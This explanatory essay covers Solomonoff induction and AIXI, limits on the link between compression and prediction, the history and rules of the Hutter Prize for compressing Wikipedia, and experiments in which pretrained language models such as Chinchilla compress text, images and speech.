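M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

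Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about code length:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the predictor's total log loss on x. The term −log₂ μ(x) is the loss of a predictor that knew the true probabilities from the start. Not knowing them adds at most K(μ) bits to the total loss, however long x is. K(μ) is the number of bits needed to send the program for μ ahead of the data.

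The average excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality relates it to errors in the probabilities. If a 1 has a true probability of p and the predictor says q, then (p − q)² is at most half of the excess loss at that step, measured in nats. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.69. So K(μ) bits of excess, added up over all time, allow a total expected squared error of at most

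(ln 2)/2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.347 × K(μ).

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictor's total expected squared error is finite, even over an endless sequence. For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of code), the total is at most about 347. A probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the predictor can make no more than about 34,700 errors of that size. Its root-mean-square error is at most about two percentage points over the first million bits and 0.06 of a point over the first billion.

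For a source with no randomness, such as the digits of π in binary, you can count mistakes directly. Every time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, M(x) falls by at least half. But M(x) can't fall below 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the program that generates the sequence. If L is 1,000, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, and all its predictions after the last one are correct.

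By the same inequality, the Solomonoff predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor a computer can run by at most the length of that predictor's program, whatever process the data come from. For example, the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama come to 128 billion bits, and at 3.7 bits per token it would compress its training text to about 55 trillion bits. The Solomonoff predictor's compressed version would be at most about 0.23% longer, and it could be far shorter. Hutter also shows that no other reasonable choice of prior weights can improve on 2^(−K(μ)) by more than a constant.

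Simple exact laws benefit most from this weighting. Hutter contrasts the weighting with the traditional assumption that every proportion of black ravens is equally likely beforehand. On that assumption, if you have seen a million ravens out of a billion and all were black, the probability that every raven is black is only about 0.1%. The Solomonoff predictor gives "all ravens are black" a substantial weight from the start, as the miniature version did with "always 1", so the law soon becomes highly probable as black ravens are observed.

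The theorem concerns the accuracy of predictions, though, not whether the predictor identifies the process behind them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that a predictor can do well without first identifying the correct distribution. The Solomonoff predictor never selects the laws of motion from its list. It gives nearly all its weight to programs that make the right predictions, and the shortest of those may or may not resemble physics.

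### Hutter's addition of goals and planning

A text predictor has no influence over the next word, whereas an agent influences what happens to it and needs more than a forecast to decide what to do. A perfect predictor of recorded chess games would give the move a typical player would make in a given position, so if the players were bad, the move would be bad too. To win, an agent also has to prefer winning and search for moves that lead to it.

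In 2000, Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an ideal agent that he called AIXI. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI uses a mixture of all computable environments, weighted towards the simple ones as in Solomonoff's predictor. It calculates the expected total of future rewards for each course of action, usually counting later rewards for less, and takes the action with the highest total. It repeats the calculation after the next observation.

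Hutter's page for the Human Knowledge Compression Contest lists "compression and utility maximization" as the key concepts for a formal definition of intelligence and describes everything else, including creativity and language, as a consequence of them. Compressing data does not determine what an agent should want, so the reward has to come from outside.

The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence uses the same weights to average an agent's rewards over all computable environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined as the agent that maximises that average.

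### What the theorem leaves out

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, you could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is over a million bits. But this short program would then have printed a string that no program of under a million bits can print, a contradiction. You can run more and more programs and record the shortest that has produced the string so far, but some programs run forever, so you never know whether a shorter one will eventually produce it. M has the same problem, except that its estimates rise towards the true value instead of falling. Hutter regards both as gold standards that practical methods, including ordinary file compressors, can only crudely approximate.

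The bound also limits only the total error, not when the errors happen. A source with a short program can print zeros for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and then change. Hutter notes that a Solomonoff predictor watching the sun rise every day would give the end of the world a higher probability on day 2²⁰ than on a typical day around it, because 2²⁰ is a simple number and a program that stops there is short. He finds this odd but "not completely absurd", since things sometimes happen on special dates.

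The bound on total errors is sometimes far too pessimistic. Hutter imagines a source that endlessly repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows up to a million errors, but after seeing the picture once, the predictor has almost nothing left to learn, and a more refined bound allows only a small constant number of further errors. Such refinements carry extra terms because, as *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains, the total is bounded only in expectation, so the future loss is small for most sequences but not all.

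Solomonoff's guarantee can be weaker for sequences that mix predictable and unpredictable parts, as text does. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider strings such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before. If fair coin tosses decide the other bits, the whole source is a simple random process and Solomonoff's bound applies. If the other bits can be anything, the errors on the repeated bits still shrink to zero, but the general bound on the sum of their squares is exponential in the length of the program that computes the pattern. For a fully computable sequence, the corresponding bound on total error grows only in proportion to the length of its program.

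### Bad choices of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which theorists represent as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction. You can run a program written for one machine on another by putting an interpreter in front of it, so the length of the shortest program changes by at most the length of the interpreter.

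That constant can still be large compared with the data. If the interpreter needs 10,000 bits, the limit for the 1,000-bit source rises from 347 to about 3,800, which is negligible over a trillion bits but almost useless as a bound over a few thousand. Hutter accepts that predictions for short strings can be arbitrary. He proposes putting everything science already knows in front of the new data, so that the predictor never starts from a short string.

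No such remedy is available for AIXI in general. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the wrong choice of universal machine can make AIXI perform very badly. One of the paper's constructions, the dogmatic prior, takes any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. AIXI then follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never breaks the rule, it never sees evidence about what would happen if it did, and the environment keeps its weight indefinitely.

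Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If the rule is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and scores 1/3, which is worse than random guessing. The threat would not affect AIXI if it maximized only its next reward, because the threat concerns later rewards. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior uses a machine that scrambles the agent's first m actions in every possible way and gives each scrambling equal weight. An agent with a lifetime of m steps therefore has the same expected reward whatever it does.

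These machines can be simple. Leike and Hutter considered accepting only machines that have a short interpreter for a standard machine, and vice versa. They calculate that a dogmatic machine that lets AIXI depart from its rule only when expected reward drops below 1 in 1,000 needs 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mainly on the length of the rule, and "do nothing" is a very short rule. They cite an earlier, failed attempt to define a natural universal machine mathematically and conclude that no answer is in sight.

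The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. The choice of machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". Extra exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a version in which the agent acts for a while on one randomly drawn hypothesis. But Leike and Hutter warn that the exploration needed to guarantee good behaviour in the long run includes actions that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

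The cause is that an agent sees only the results of what it did, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed and so eventually gets enough data to overcome a bad starting point. AIXI does learn to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, with few errors in total, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

### Perfect compression without prediction

The theorem also requires the mixture to include the process that generated the data, with a known weight. A good but imperfect compressor has no such guarantee, and its average code length doesn't show where it wastes bits. Suppose a rule determines one bit in every thousand and the other 999 are coin tosses. A compressor that misses the rule entirely still gets within about 0.1% of the best possible size.

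Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, have since found a deeper gap between compression and prediction. They consider only programs whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the data, since any usable compressor or language model must run in a reasonable time. They first prove that the compressors equivalent to next-token predictors are those that preserve order. If one text comes before another in dictionary order, its code must also come before the other's code in dictionary order.

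Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the intervals for E, H and T in alphabetical order. So an efficient predictor whose average total log loss is within δ bits of the entropy gives an efficient order-preserving compressor whose average output length is within δ + 2 bits of the entropy, where the 2 bits are arithmetic coding's overhead.

The conversion from compressor to predictor is harder. A decoder fed random bits will produce a given text with a probability of at least 2 to the minus the length of that text's code. This defines a distribution over texts whose log loss, in bits, is no greater than the code length. To use it to predict the next token, you need to know what fraction of random strings decode to texts that begin with, say, "the cat". If the compressor preserves order, those strings form one unbroken run, and you can find both ends by binary search. If it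 doesn't, they may be scattered among a huge number of others, with no quick way to count them.

Delétang and colleagues used a simpler conversion, based on how much each candidate symbol lengthens the file. It works for any compressor but can introduce an error at every symbol. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands on 0 with a probability of 0.6. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so this method always gives odds that are powers of two, and the closest it can get to the true odds of 3 to 2 is 2 to 1. That wastes at least 0.014 bits per toss, or 14,000 bits over a million tosses. Mazor and colleagues suggest that the need for order explains why predictors made from ordinary compressors have performed so poorly.

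They then prove that order is necessary if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. No one has proved that such functions exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do. If they do exist, so do pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.

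Suppose a generator turns a random seed of 1,000 bits into 2,000 bits, and a file contains those 2,000 bits followed by the seed, for 3,000 bits in total. A compressor can keep only the seed, and its decoder can rerun the generator to recover the rest. Both steps are fast, and the code is 1,000 bits long. This equals the entropy of the source, so no lossless compressor could do better on average.

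A next-token predictor has to predict the generator's output before it sees the seed. If an efficient predictor did noticeably better than one bit per bit on that output, you could use it to tell the output from coin tosses by checking whether it gave a string an unusually high probability. Truly random strings would rarely pass this test, because the predictor's probabilities add up to one and so only a small fraction of strings can get such a high probability. Generator outputs would pass far more often, so the generator would not be secure. The predictor therefore needs close to 2,000 bits for the output alone, about twice the length of the compressor's whole file. Mazor and colleagues prove that for long enough seeds this excess is always nearly as large as the seed, so no fixed constant like the 2 bits above can cover it.

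If the seed came first, the gap would vanish, because a predictor could read the seed, run the generator and predict the rest. The Solomonoff predictor does well with either order because it has unlimited time to try every seed, and usually only one seed would still fit after roughly the first thousand bits. The gap therefore comes from limits on computing time, which Solomonoff's theorem does not account for.

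Ordinary prose contains little data of this sort, though web pages sometimes print a cryptographic checksum before the file it was computed from. A compressor can drop the checksum and recompute it later, while a predictor reading left to right incurs a loss on every bit of it. Mazor and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a weakened sense, any efficient near-optimal compressor yields an efficient predictor that is approximately as good.

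### The four claims after the theorems

Compression isn't the same as general intelligence, even in Hutter's theory, because his ideal agent, AIXI, needs a reward and a planner as well as a compressor. If one-way functions exist, efficient compression isn't even the same as efficient prediction.

The claim that compression is sufficient for general intelligence holds in the ideal case, with conditions. A perfect compressor of a rich enough stream of data would predict any computable source almost as well as if it knew the source's rules. Adding a goal and unlimited planning would turn it into a very general agent. But the agent might also need a sensible choice of reference machine and enough exploration, and no one can build the compressor.

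The claim that compressing data rules out general intelligence fails as a general principle. The Solomonoff predictor only assigns probabilities to data, which is all that lossless compression requires, yet it would learn the rule behind the digits of π. Someone who thinks language models lack understanding has to point to a way they fall short of this ideal, as Chiang did with GPT-3's mistakes in arithmetic.

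The theorems don't settle the evidence claim. They compare the ideal predictor with other predictors, and they don't show that a real system whose code is 5% shorter than another's is any more capable.

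## The Hutter Prize, twenty years of compressing Wikipedia

Solomonoff's theorems can't establish whether a real program that compresses slightly better than its rivals is any more capable. Marcus Hutter thinks it probably is, and since 2006 he has paid people to write such programs. He first offered a fund of €50,000 for compressing enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the fund to €500,000 and moved to enwik9, the first billion bytes of the same copy. "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers," he writes in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. He hopes the contest will lead to artificial general intelligence.

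### What the score includes

An entrant submits a compressor that reads enwik9 and writes an archive. The archive is a program that must print exactly those billion bytes when it runs with no input. The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of the archive, a strict form of the adjusted compression rate. Neither program may use the network, a dictionary or any other outside file.

Hutter explains these rules in the contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*. If the decompressor didn't count, someone could write a one-gigabyte decompressor that contained enwik9, and the archive could be empty. Counting the compressor stops an entrant from working out the archive on a supercomputer and submitting a "compressor" that ignores its input and writes out the finished archive.

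Under Hutter Prize rules, each program must finish within 70,000 hours divided by the computer's score on Geekbench 5, a speed test. One of the test machines, a Lenovo laptop, scores about 1,427 on a single core, so programs have about 49 hours to run on it. A program can use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk but no GPU, the type of chip companies use to train language models. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%. An improvement of x% earns x% of the fund, which stays at €500,000 however much Hutter pays out. Winners must also publish their source code.

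Hutter defends the limits partly on grounds of fairness. The first winner, Alexander Rhatushnyak, had no suitable computer and cycled eight kilometres to a friend's to test his code. The limits also rule out brute force, because with unlimited time a program could search through all shorter programs for one that prints enwik9. In theory, a program should be penalised one bit for every doubling of its running time. But a program that took 30 days instead of one second would then be penalised only 21 bits, so Hutter sets a fixed limit.

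### Twelve missing words

Hutter argues that compression needs understanding because "the more you understand, the more you can delete from the text without loss". As an example, he removes twelve words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and similar markup languages. A reader who knows no English could guess three of them by matching patterns. "HTML and XML documents" appears near the beginning, so HTML and XML probably fill the two gaps before "documents" at the end. Similarly, "character" probably fills a gap before "entity", because the two words appear together earlier in the passage. A reader of English could also supply "represented" by knowing verb forms, and "two" by counting the types listed later in the sentence. Filling the first gap with SGML takes some knowledge of markup languages.

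Suppose a predictor that knows the subject gives SGML a probability of 1/4, and one that doesn't gives it 1/4,096. The first needs 2 bits to encode it and the second needs 12, so the knowledge saves 10 bits. The next award requires saving about 1.1 million bytes, or 8.9 million bits, which is nearly 900,000 times as much. Hutter's example shows that understanding can shorten the code, but so can learning how Wikipedia lays out its tables, and both savings count equally toward the score.

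Hutter thinks human brains are probably lossy compressors, but the contest requires an exact copy. One reason he gives is that errors are hard to tell from information. Someone who types y for z may be using another country's keyboard, and that country may be related to the subject of the article. Correcting the typing would remove a connection that a compressor could use to save bits. He adds that a lossy compressor can be made lossless by including a table of corrections. He expects the table to be small and says that every contestant has to encode the same errors.

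This works for spelling mistakes, which are rare in enwik9, but not for paraphrase. A compressor that kept the meaning of every article but changed the wording would need a huge table to restore the original sentences. Much of the code for enwik9 must therefore record word choices such as "began" over "started", which are the water in Fortnow's frozen-concentrate analogy.

### The records

The file compressor gzip reduces enwik9 to about 322.6 million bytes. The programmer Adam Gordon Bell tried simpler methods on enwik8 for an episode of his podcast. Bell reports in *The Hutter Prize* that replacing each run of identical characters with a count nearly doubled the file, to 189 million bytes. Giving common characters shorter codes reduced enwik8 to 64 million bytes, compared with about 36 million for gzip.

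Rhatushnyak won all four awards for enwik8 between 2006 and 2017 and reduced the record from 18.3 million bytes to 15.3 million. His program phda9 then set the baseline for the larger file. Nobody beat it for nearly a year, so from January 2021 Hutter relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day. Artemiy Margaritov then beat the original baseline by more than 1%, so he didn't need the relaxed target, but it increased his award.

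| Date | Program | Author | Official size (bytes) | Bits per character | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | none (baseline) |
| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | €6,911 |
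| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | €7,950 |

The record compressed size of enwik9 fell by 5% in about five years, in line with Hutter's expectation of at most 1% a year. At Shannon's lower estimate for English, 0.6 bits per character, the file would compress to 75 million bytes. Reaching that from the 2024 record would take about 39 years at 1% a year. Shannon's estimate applies only loosely, because about a quarter of the file is tables, links and other markup.

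At the end of April 2026, the Hutter Prize listed no winner after September 2024. The eight awards so far total €37,895. People are still entering. *cmix-obias* (2026) describes a submission derived from another new program, cmix-lex, but mentions no award.

The size of the 2024 winner differs between lists because they count different things. The archive alone is 110,351,665 bytes, the figure on the Large Text Compression Benchmark, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney's ranking for the same file. Bowery (2024), in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*, adds the compressor's 441,463 bytes, for the official total of 110,793,128. For phda9, the archive is 116,544,849 bytes and the program 42,944. Mahoney's list counts the program once, for a total of 116,587,793, while the official figure counts it three times, which matches the contest's rule of counting a separate compressor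 once and its decompressor twice.

### How the winners combine small models

Every program in the table uses context mixing. Dozens or hundreds of small models each use a different context to predict the next bit of the file. One might use the previous three characters, another the current word so far, and another the cell above in a table. Each model estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 from what followed its context earlier in the file. A mixer combines these estimates into one probability for the arithmetic coder.

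The mixer usually converts each model's probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies the log odds by that model's weight, adds the results and converts the sum back to a probability. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1 and another gives 0.6. Their log odds are 2.197 and 0.405. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the sum is 1.92, which converts to a probability of 0.872. If the next bit is 1, encoding it then takes 0.20 bits.

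The mixer then adjusts each weight by multiplying its error, 1 − 0.872 = 0.128, by that model's log odds and a small learning rate. With a rate of 0.02, the first weight rises to 0.8056 and the second to 0.4010, so the mixer relies more on the model that gave the correct bit a higher probability. If two models with weights of 0.8 both predict 0.9, the combined probability is 0.97, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.9. The decoder makes the same adjustments after each bit, so the archive doesn't have to include the weights. Context mixing is therefore a form of online coding, and the mixer is a very small neural network.

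Much of the recent progress came from choosing better contexts. The February 2024 winner uses contexts for wiki links, tables, columns, lists, quotations and brackets, and divides most contexts among 30 main predictors, according to its project description, *fx-cmix*. Its successor added simple language processing, a single-pass transformation of Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles, according to *fx2-cmix*. The language processing identifies parts of speech, reduces words to their stems and recognises very common words, as Alex Fraser of the Technical University of Munich explains in a talk, *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026).

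### Whether the winners became more intelligent

The contest measures only size, so it gives no direct evidence that the winning programs got better at anything else. Fraser says nobody knows how they win: "Are they learning syntax? Semantics? Or just formatting?" He suspects that deep understanding doesn't help, because a model of how an article develops its argument would add more to the program's size than it saved in the archive. Winning programs often exploit the XML code around the articles and the conventions of English Wikipedia instead. Some entrants removed code for compressing images from their winning programs, which made them smaller but less general.

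Hutter, by contrast, argues that hand-written rules won't bring much progress and that a compressor that learns grammar and meaning from the file will beat one with thousands of rules. Learned knowledge adds nothing to the size of the program, so Fraser's objection applies mainly to rules a programmer writes in. But the program has to learn it from a single gigabyte, in about two days on a laptop. Hutter also predicts that such a compressor would work well on other text. Fraser thinks recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9, though the older PAQ8 family they descend from doesn't seem to be. Running the winners on other encyclopedias and books would help settle this, but the rules allow an entry to fail on any file except enwik9.

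The contest does well by Chollet's measure in one respect. It limits both the built-in knowledge (the program) and the experience (the file), so a smaller total should mean that a program learned more from the same experience. Its weakness is that people supplied much of the knowledge. For example, a programmer noticed that the cells in a table column resemble one another and wrote a context that uses this.

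### A trillion bytes of model for a billion bytes of text

In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen calls the contest theoretically elegant but irrelevant in practice. He argues that AI advanced through huge models, huge collections of text and specialised chips, and that the rules exclude all three. He says the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after 20 years.

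Gwern's main example is a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the model has to compress 800 terabytes of text before the saving covers its size. On enwik9 it would save only 1.25 million bytes, which would be just enough for an award if the model's size didn't count, but the extra terabyte would add a trillion bytes to the score.

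Hutter's answer is online coding, which keeps the trained weights out of the archive. Fabrice Bellard's program nncp does this by training a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a GPU while compressing. In March 2026, Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranked nncp first with 107,261,318 bytes. The context-mixing program cmix, on which recent prizewinners build, was second with 108,244,767. Mahoney counts the size of the decompressor but sets no limits on hardware. Neither program could enter the prize contest, because cmix took 173 hours and 31 GB of memory and nncp took 67 hours with a GPU.

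Nncp's total was only 2.8% smaller than the prizewinner's archive, which suggests that the size rule isn't the main limit on neural networks on enwik9. A network that learns online learns only from the file, whereas a large language model has already been trained on trillions of words. The language model can predict Wikipedia much better than any of these programs, but its weights would count toward its total size.

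Training a small network in advance can save more bytes than storing its weights takes up. In *tufazip* (2026), Tommy He of Tufa Labs describes an attempt on the benchmark that uses a Transformer with 163 million weights. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 326 million bytes, but the compressed file and decoder together take up only 105,388,353. He trained a smaller network in advance and stored its 34 million weights in 4.33 million bytes, about one bit per weight. The program copies the smaller network's two layers to fill twelve, and all twelve keep learning as it compresses the file. Some prize entrants do the same on a much smaller scale. For example, *cmix-obias* includes 23,002 bytes of weights for a small network trained in advance. Its developers also made the program 76% faster and used the time saved to run a larger network of another kind, so the limit on computing time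 mattered as well as the limit on size.

Tufazip was second on the benchmark when He submitted it in September 2026, and its total is about 1.9 million bytes smaller than nncp's. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat its score, though none relied on a neural network alone. Tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week to compress or decompress the file, so online training avoids storing the weights but still requires a lot of computing.

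Gwern wants to stop counting the size of the model. Entrants would train on any existing text and submit a frozen model, which the organisers would test on later edits to Wikipedia, since it couldn't have memorised those. Every entry would get the same fixed amount of computing power. Entrants would also receive the current champion's prediction for each token and would score only by improving on it.

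Hutter avoided a separate test set because it might leak into the training data, and Gwern's use of future text largely removes that risk. But such a contest would reward whatever a model already knew about the world, including what it had stored. Hutter's contest counts that stored knowledge toward the size of the entry. He says that if enwik9 contains too little knowledge, the contest should use a larger file.

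## A language model compresses images and speech

The programs that win the Hutter Prize learn from the same encyclopedia they compress. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues instead took language models already trained to predict text and used them to compress photographs, speech and Wikipedia. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind, and one member was Hutter himself.

### Three gigabytes in small pieces

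The researchers prepared a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. The text was enwik9. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. The researchers cut out patches of 32 by 64 pixels, converted them to greyscale so that each pixel took one byte, and joined the rows of each patch end to end. The speech came from LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings with 16,000 samples a second. The researchers reduced each sample from two bytes to one.

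They divided all the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes, so each image patch made one piece. A piece of speech lasts about an eighth of a second. (The paper gives 64 milliseconds, which would be right for two-byte samples.) The language models compressed each piece without access to earlier ones.

The main models were three versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights. Chinchilla's training data was text from books and websites, including Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers also trained much smaller Transformers on enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9. An arithmetic coder used each model's probabilities to compress the data. For comparison, the researchers ran gzip, LZMA2 (used in 7-Zip), PNG (designed for images) and FLAC (designed for sound). They included random bytes as a check, because no program should be able to shrink those.

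The table gives raw compression rates in per cent.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Speech | Images | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 36.4 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 57.9 | 100.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 32.2 | 58.5 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 30.9 | 61.9 | 107.8 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 228.2 | 215.8 | 224.0 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 24.9 | 62.2 | 108.8 |
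| Chinchilla, 7 billion weights | 10.2 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 101.6 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 100.8 |

The largest Chinchilla had the lowest compression rate on all three kinds of real data, even though it worked on short pieces while the four ordinary programs could use the whole gigabyte. When the researchers gave gzip the same short pieces, its rate on Wikipedia rose from 32.3% to 48.1%.

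PNG and FLAC are weaker baselines here than they might seem. LZMA2, a general-purpose compression program, slightly beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech. PNG is designed for whole pictures and FLAC for long recordings with finer samples, but the test used neither kind of file.

The paper's abstract gives lower rates for the largest Chinchilla than the table does, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. Both are lower by 4.6 percentage points, or about 94 bytes per piece. The identical gap suggests that the researchers changed how they counted some fixed overhead, rather than the model or dataset, but the paper doesn't explain it. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compresses both images and speech better than the ordinary programs do.

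The researchers do explain another fixed 12.5 percentage points in every image and speech rate. Chinchilla accepts text, and the standard ASCII character set has 128 characters, while a byte has 256 possible values. So they halved every pixel and sound sample, turned the result into a character, and stored the leftover bit, one of every eight, uncompressed. The largest Chinchilla compressed the other seven bits of each pixel to an average of 2.8 bits, and those of each sound sample to 0.7 bits.

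### How a text model can predict sound

After this conversion, a piece of speech is a string of 2,048 letters, digits and punctuation marks. A quiet moment might look like "@A@@?@AB", where each character is close to the one before it in ASCII order. Chinchilla's engineers didn't train it on sound, and Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely that its training text contained many encoded images or recordings.

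"Language Modeling Is Compression" attributes the result to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to the text in front of it without changing its weights. Pretraining encourages this because documents differ so much. One page keeps repeating an unusual surname, another is a column of prices, and a third is a program with its own variable names. To predict the rest of such a page, a model has to use the beginning to work out what kind of page it is. The Solomonoff predictor adapts similarly by shifting probability to the programs that fit the data so far.

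A rough calculation with invented numbers shows that a predictor can match PNG without any information about what a photograph depicts. Suppose the beginning of a patch indicates that each pixel is usually within four brightness steps of the one before it. A predictor could then divide 95% of its probability equally among those nine characters and the rest among the other 119. A pixel within the range would take 3.2 bits to encode, and one outside it would take 11.2. If 95% of pixels fall within the range, the average is 3.6 bits, or 4.6 with the stored bit. That is 58% of a byte, about the same as PNG's rate.

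Delétang and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring how the compression rate changed as a sequence got longer, averaging over 100 sequences of each kind. Most rates fell quickly, although the weights stayed the same. Bigger models also adapted better. The smallest Chinchilla compressed images less well than PNG, and the two larger ones beat it.

### Why the small Transformer made images larger

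The Transformer with 3.2 million weights compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its size, but it more than doubled the size of the images. If it had given all 128 characters equal probability, it would have used 7 bits for each pixel, plus the stored bit, for a rate of exactly 100%. It used about 16.3 bits instead of 7, which means it typically gave the character that came next a probability of 1 in 80,000. Training on Wikipedia had made it confident about which characters follow which, but those predictions were badly wrong on photographs, and log loss is high when a confident prediction is wrong.

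Unlike Chinchilla, the small model hardly adapted. Its rate on images (215.8%) was almost as bad as its rate on random bytes (224.0%), so it found very little pattern in the photographs. It did worse on images than a Transformer a quarter of its size (185.1%), though it did better on Wikipedia (17.0% against 21.7%). Among these small models, the one that compressed text better compressed everything else worse. This is a problem for the evidence claim if the evidence is a compression rate on a single kind of file.

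The small models may simply have needed more data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to about 20 million weights on 165 gigabytes of raw bytes from text, images, sound or a mixture of them. They then froze each model and used it to compress a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources outside the training set, counting the weights as part of the compressed size.

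The models did well on kinds of data they had trained on. On sound, the best one had a rate of 49%, against 54% for FLAC and 51% for Bellard's nncp, which trains a Transformer while it compresses. On images, the models also beat JPEG-XL, a format that is newer than PNG and that Delétang and colleagues hadn't tested. The two studies' rates aren't comparable, because they used different recordings and images. A model trained on 55 gigabytes each of text, images and sound did almost as well on text as one trained on 165 gigabytes of text alone.

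Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues found that none of the models beat the standard programs on a kind of data that was missing from its training. The size of the weights doesn't explain this, because they took up at most 40 megabytes, or about 4 percentage points of the compression ratio. There was also little sign that training on one kind of data helped with another. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text mixed with an equal amount of images or sound.

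Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues conclude that small and very large models differ qualitatively, since only the large ones have compressed kinds of data absent from their training. They say they can't rule out transfer between kinds of data in other small models or datasets. Size may not be the only cause of this difference, though. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text, and it processes tokens while the small models process single bytes. Both papers vary some of these factors within a limited range, but neither isolates which one gives Chinchilla its advantage.

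### Memorisation and continuation

Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, or 0.66 bits per character, but this score may partly reflect memorisation because Wikipedia was in its training data. The same may be true of the Wikipedia figure that Valmeekam and colleagues reported for a Llama model. That model compressed a newly released book less well, but a book also differs from an encyclopedia, so the gap can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

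Memorisation can't easily explain the results on images and speech, because strings of characters that encode patches of ImageNet photographs were very unlikely to be in the training text. Chinchilla still found patterns in this data, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the imitation reading, in which a language model can only reproduce versions of its sources.

Delétang and colleagues also used the compressors as predictors to test what kind of patterns they had found. They gave gzip and Chinchilla the beginning of a piece of data and had them generate the rest. For gzip, they calculated the probability of each possible next byte from how much it would lengthen the compressed file, then picked a byte at random according to those probabilities.

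The text example was a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords that breaks off at the words "he or". gzip continued it with strings such as "Suasa8g thformp0iufoof". The output is nonsense partly because gzip writes whole bytes, so many candidates lengthen the file by the same amount and get the same probability. The researchers add that looking only one step ahead biases gzip's choices, and that looking several steps ahead would probably help.

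The largest Chinchilla model generated "she may use either title, but the hereditary peerage is considered to be superior." This is fluent and on topic, but the article says that such a peer stays in the House without needing an election. None of the nine continuations from the three Chinchilla models matched the original. If a model had stored the passage as firmly as Llama 3.1 70B stored parts of *Harry Potter*, the original wording would probably have appeared. One passage is weak evidence about the rest of the encyclopedia, though.

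Chinchilla did much worse at continuing sound and images. Given the first half of a sound clip, it fell into a repeating loop. Although it compressed photographs better than PNG, it couldn't complete an image when given the left half of every row. Its output was less noisy than gzip's, but the researchers call the images from both programs incoherent.

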